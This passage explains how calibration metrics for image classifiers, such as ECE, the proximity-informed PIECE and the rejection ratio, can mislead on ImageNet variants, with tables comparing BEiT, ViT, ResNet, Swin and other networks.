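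If a network gives a picture scores of 4 for "Persian cat", 2 for "lynx" and 1 for "candle", but "Persian cat" is not one of the test's 200 classes, the softmax uses only the other two scores. This raises the confidence in "lynx" from 11% to 73%. If the picture shows a candle, the prediction counts as a confident mistake, although the network originally gave "lynx" a low probability.

Restricting the outputs to ImageNet-R's classes can also remove underconfidence. A network that exactly reproduced label-smoothed targets would have 90% confidence on ordinary images, but about 98% once the other 800 classes were dropped. This would remove most of its underconfidence before the change of style had any effect. For networks trained with label smoothing, the difference in ECE between ordinary images and ImageNet-R therefore comes partly from dropping classes.

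Temperature scaling adds another mismatch on test sets with fewer classes, because the 2021 study fitted the temperature on ordinary ImageNet images, which cover all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch keep every class and avoid both problems.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

A network can have a low ECE even when its confidence is far off, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng et al., 2023) gives an example with two equally common kinds of image. The network has 70% confidence in every prediction, but it is right on 50% of one kind and 90% of the other. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0, even though its confidence is off by 20 points on each kind.

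They looked for this pattern in unusual pictures, such as rare poses or uncommon breeds. They measured how typical a picture is by its proximity, which is high when the network's internal features for it are close to those of its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out set. They then tested 504 trained networks from timm on ordinary ImageNet images in three steps:

1. They sorted the pictures into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest groups.
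2. They matched pictures from one group with pictures from the other that had nearly the same confidence, and discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than five points.
3. They subtracted the accuracy of the low-proximity pictures from that of the high-proximity ones. Without any bias the difference would be about zero, because the confidences match.

At the same confidence, networks were usually less accurate on unusual (low-proximity) images. The difference was statistically significant for more than 80% of the networks, and for 72% after correcting for multiple tests. Temperature scaling didn't noticeably help, which is unsurprising because it applies the same constant to every image. The networks had also overfitted the unusual images far more. Accuracy was 31.7 points higher on training images than on validation images in the low-proximity group, but only 0.6 points higher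 in the high-proximity group.

Xiong and colleagues report that transformers were more prone to this bias than convolutional networks. If so, ECE would understate miscalibration more for transformers, because more of their errors would cancel. But the bias also increased with accuracy, and many of the convolutional networks with little bias were older and less accurate. Among the more accurate networks, the transformers that Xiong and colleagues name (DeiT, XCiT, CaiT and SwinV2) still had more bias than the ResNets. These transformers mostly come from newer training recipes, and DeiT is outside the group of ViTs that Galil and colleagues found to be best calibrated, so the difference could come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

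To measure the hidden error, they divided each of 15 confidence bins into ten groups by proximity and averaged the gap over the 150 cells. They call this average the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE). The table gives their results for four networks on ordinary images, in per cent, before any correction and after a version of isotonic regression.

| Network | ECE, uncorrected | PIECE, uncorrected | ECE, corrected | PIECE, corrected |
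|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Mixer | 10.9 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| ViT | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

After correction, PIECE is two to four times as high as ECE, but much of that difference is the same sampling excess that affects ECE. The test used 25,000 images, or about 167 per cell. A perfectly calibrated network with network P's accuracy profile would have a PIECE of about 1.8%, roughly the same as BEiT, ResNet-50 and ViT. Only Mixer is clearly above that level. ViT's low ECE on ordinary images therefore doesn't seem to miss much of the error that PIECE measures.

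The Mixer result also differs from the 2021 comparison, where Mixer and ViT were about equally well calibrated. This Mixer came from a public library, so it probably lacked the JFT pretraining of the 2021 models. Its ECE was still 5.2% after temperature scaling, so average overconfidence or underconfidence can't fully explain the difference.

Cancellation may matter more under shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, a large ViT pretrained with CLIP had an uncorrected ECE of 3.9% and a PIECE of 6.3%. With about 333 images per cell, sampling is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Xiong and colleagues did not report a similar test of BiT and ConvNeXt on sketches, which would show whether cancellation hides more error in transformers than in convolutional networks.

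### Calibration and the ranking of predictions

ECE and some of its alternatives do not measure how well a network ranks its predictions. Galil and colleagues computed several measures for two hypothetical classifiers. Model A is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, while model B ranks its predictions perfectly but is right only 40% of the time.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
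|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| Chance that a right answer has more confidence than a wrong one | 0.5 | 1 | B |

Network A scores better on both negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, mainly because it is much more accurate. This limits what the 2021 study's extra metrics can establish, since agreement among ECE, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score doesn't imply that a network ranks its predictions well.

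Across the 523 classifiers, better-calibrated networks tended to rank their predictions better, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and the ranking score in the last row. The sign of the correlation differed between families. It was −0.74 for 33 ResNets but +0.76 for 28 XCiTs, whose better-calibrated members tended to be worse at ranking.

There is some disagreement about how to score ranking. Critics of the score that Galil and colleagues use point out that it can rise when a classifier gets worse. If a network's least confident right answers became wrong and its confidences stayed the same, accuracy would fall but the score would rise, because the new mistakes would all have low confidence. Galil and colleagues reply that the altered network really is better at knowing when it is wrong, and that real networks don't change in this way. Pinto and colleagues instead chose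 the rejection ratio because it doesn't favour more accurate models. A ratio of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The table compares it with ECE (in per cent) for the largest network in each family, using the recommended preprocessing and no temperature scaling.

| Network | ECE, ordinary | Rejection ratio, ordinary | ECE, V2 | Rejection ratio, V2 | ECE, Sketch | Rejection ratio, Sketch |
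|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | 6.3 | 0.72 | 10.9 | 0.65 | 25.5 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.4 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 0.70 | 11.2 | 0.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 0.76 | 5.5 | 0.73 | 10.6 | 0.70 |
| Swin-L | 5.7 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 0.69 | 8.7 | 0.64 |

BiT-R152x4 comes last on every measure, but the best network depends on the measure. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, Swin-L has the lowest ECE, while ViT-L/16 has the highest rejection ratio. ViT-L/16 is only just ahead of ConvNeXt-XL on ImageNet-Sketch, and the comparison uses one trained network of each kind, so their order could easily change.

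The rejection ratio is much less reliable on ImageNet-A. BiT-R152x4 scored 0.92 on that dataset with the shared preprocessing, far ahead of every other network, and 0.24 with the recommended preprocessing. The second score is more plausible, because the recommended preprocessing also nearly doubled the network's accuracy and cut its ECE by more than half. The scores on ImageNet-R were also unstable, so the networks' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is best compared on ordinary images, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.
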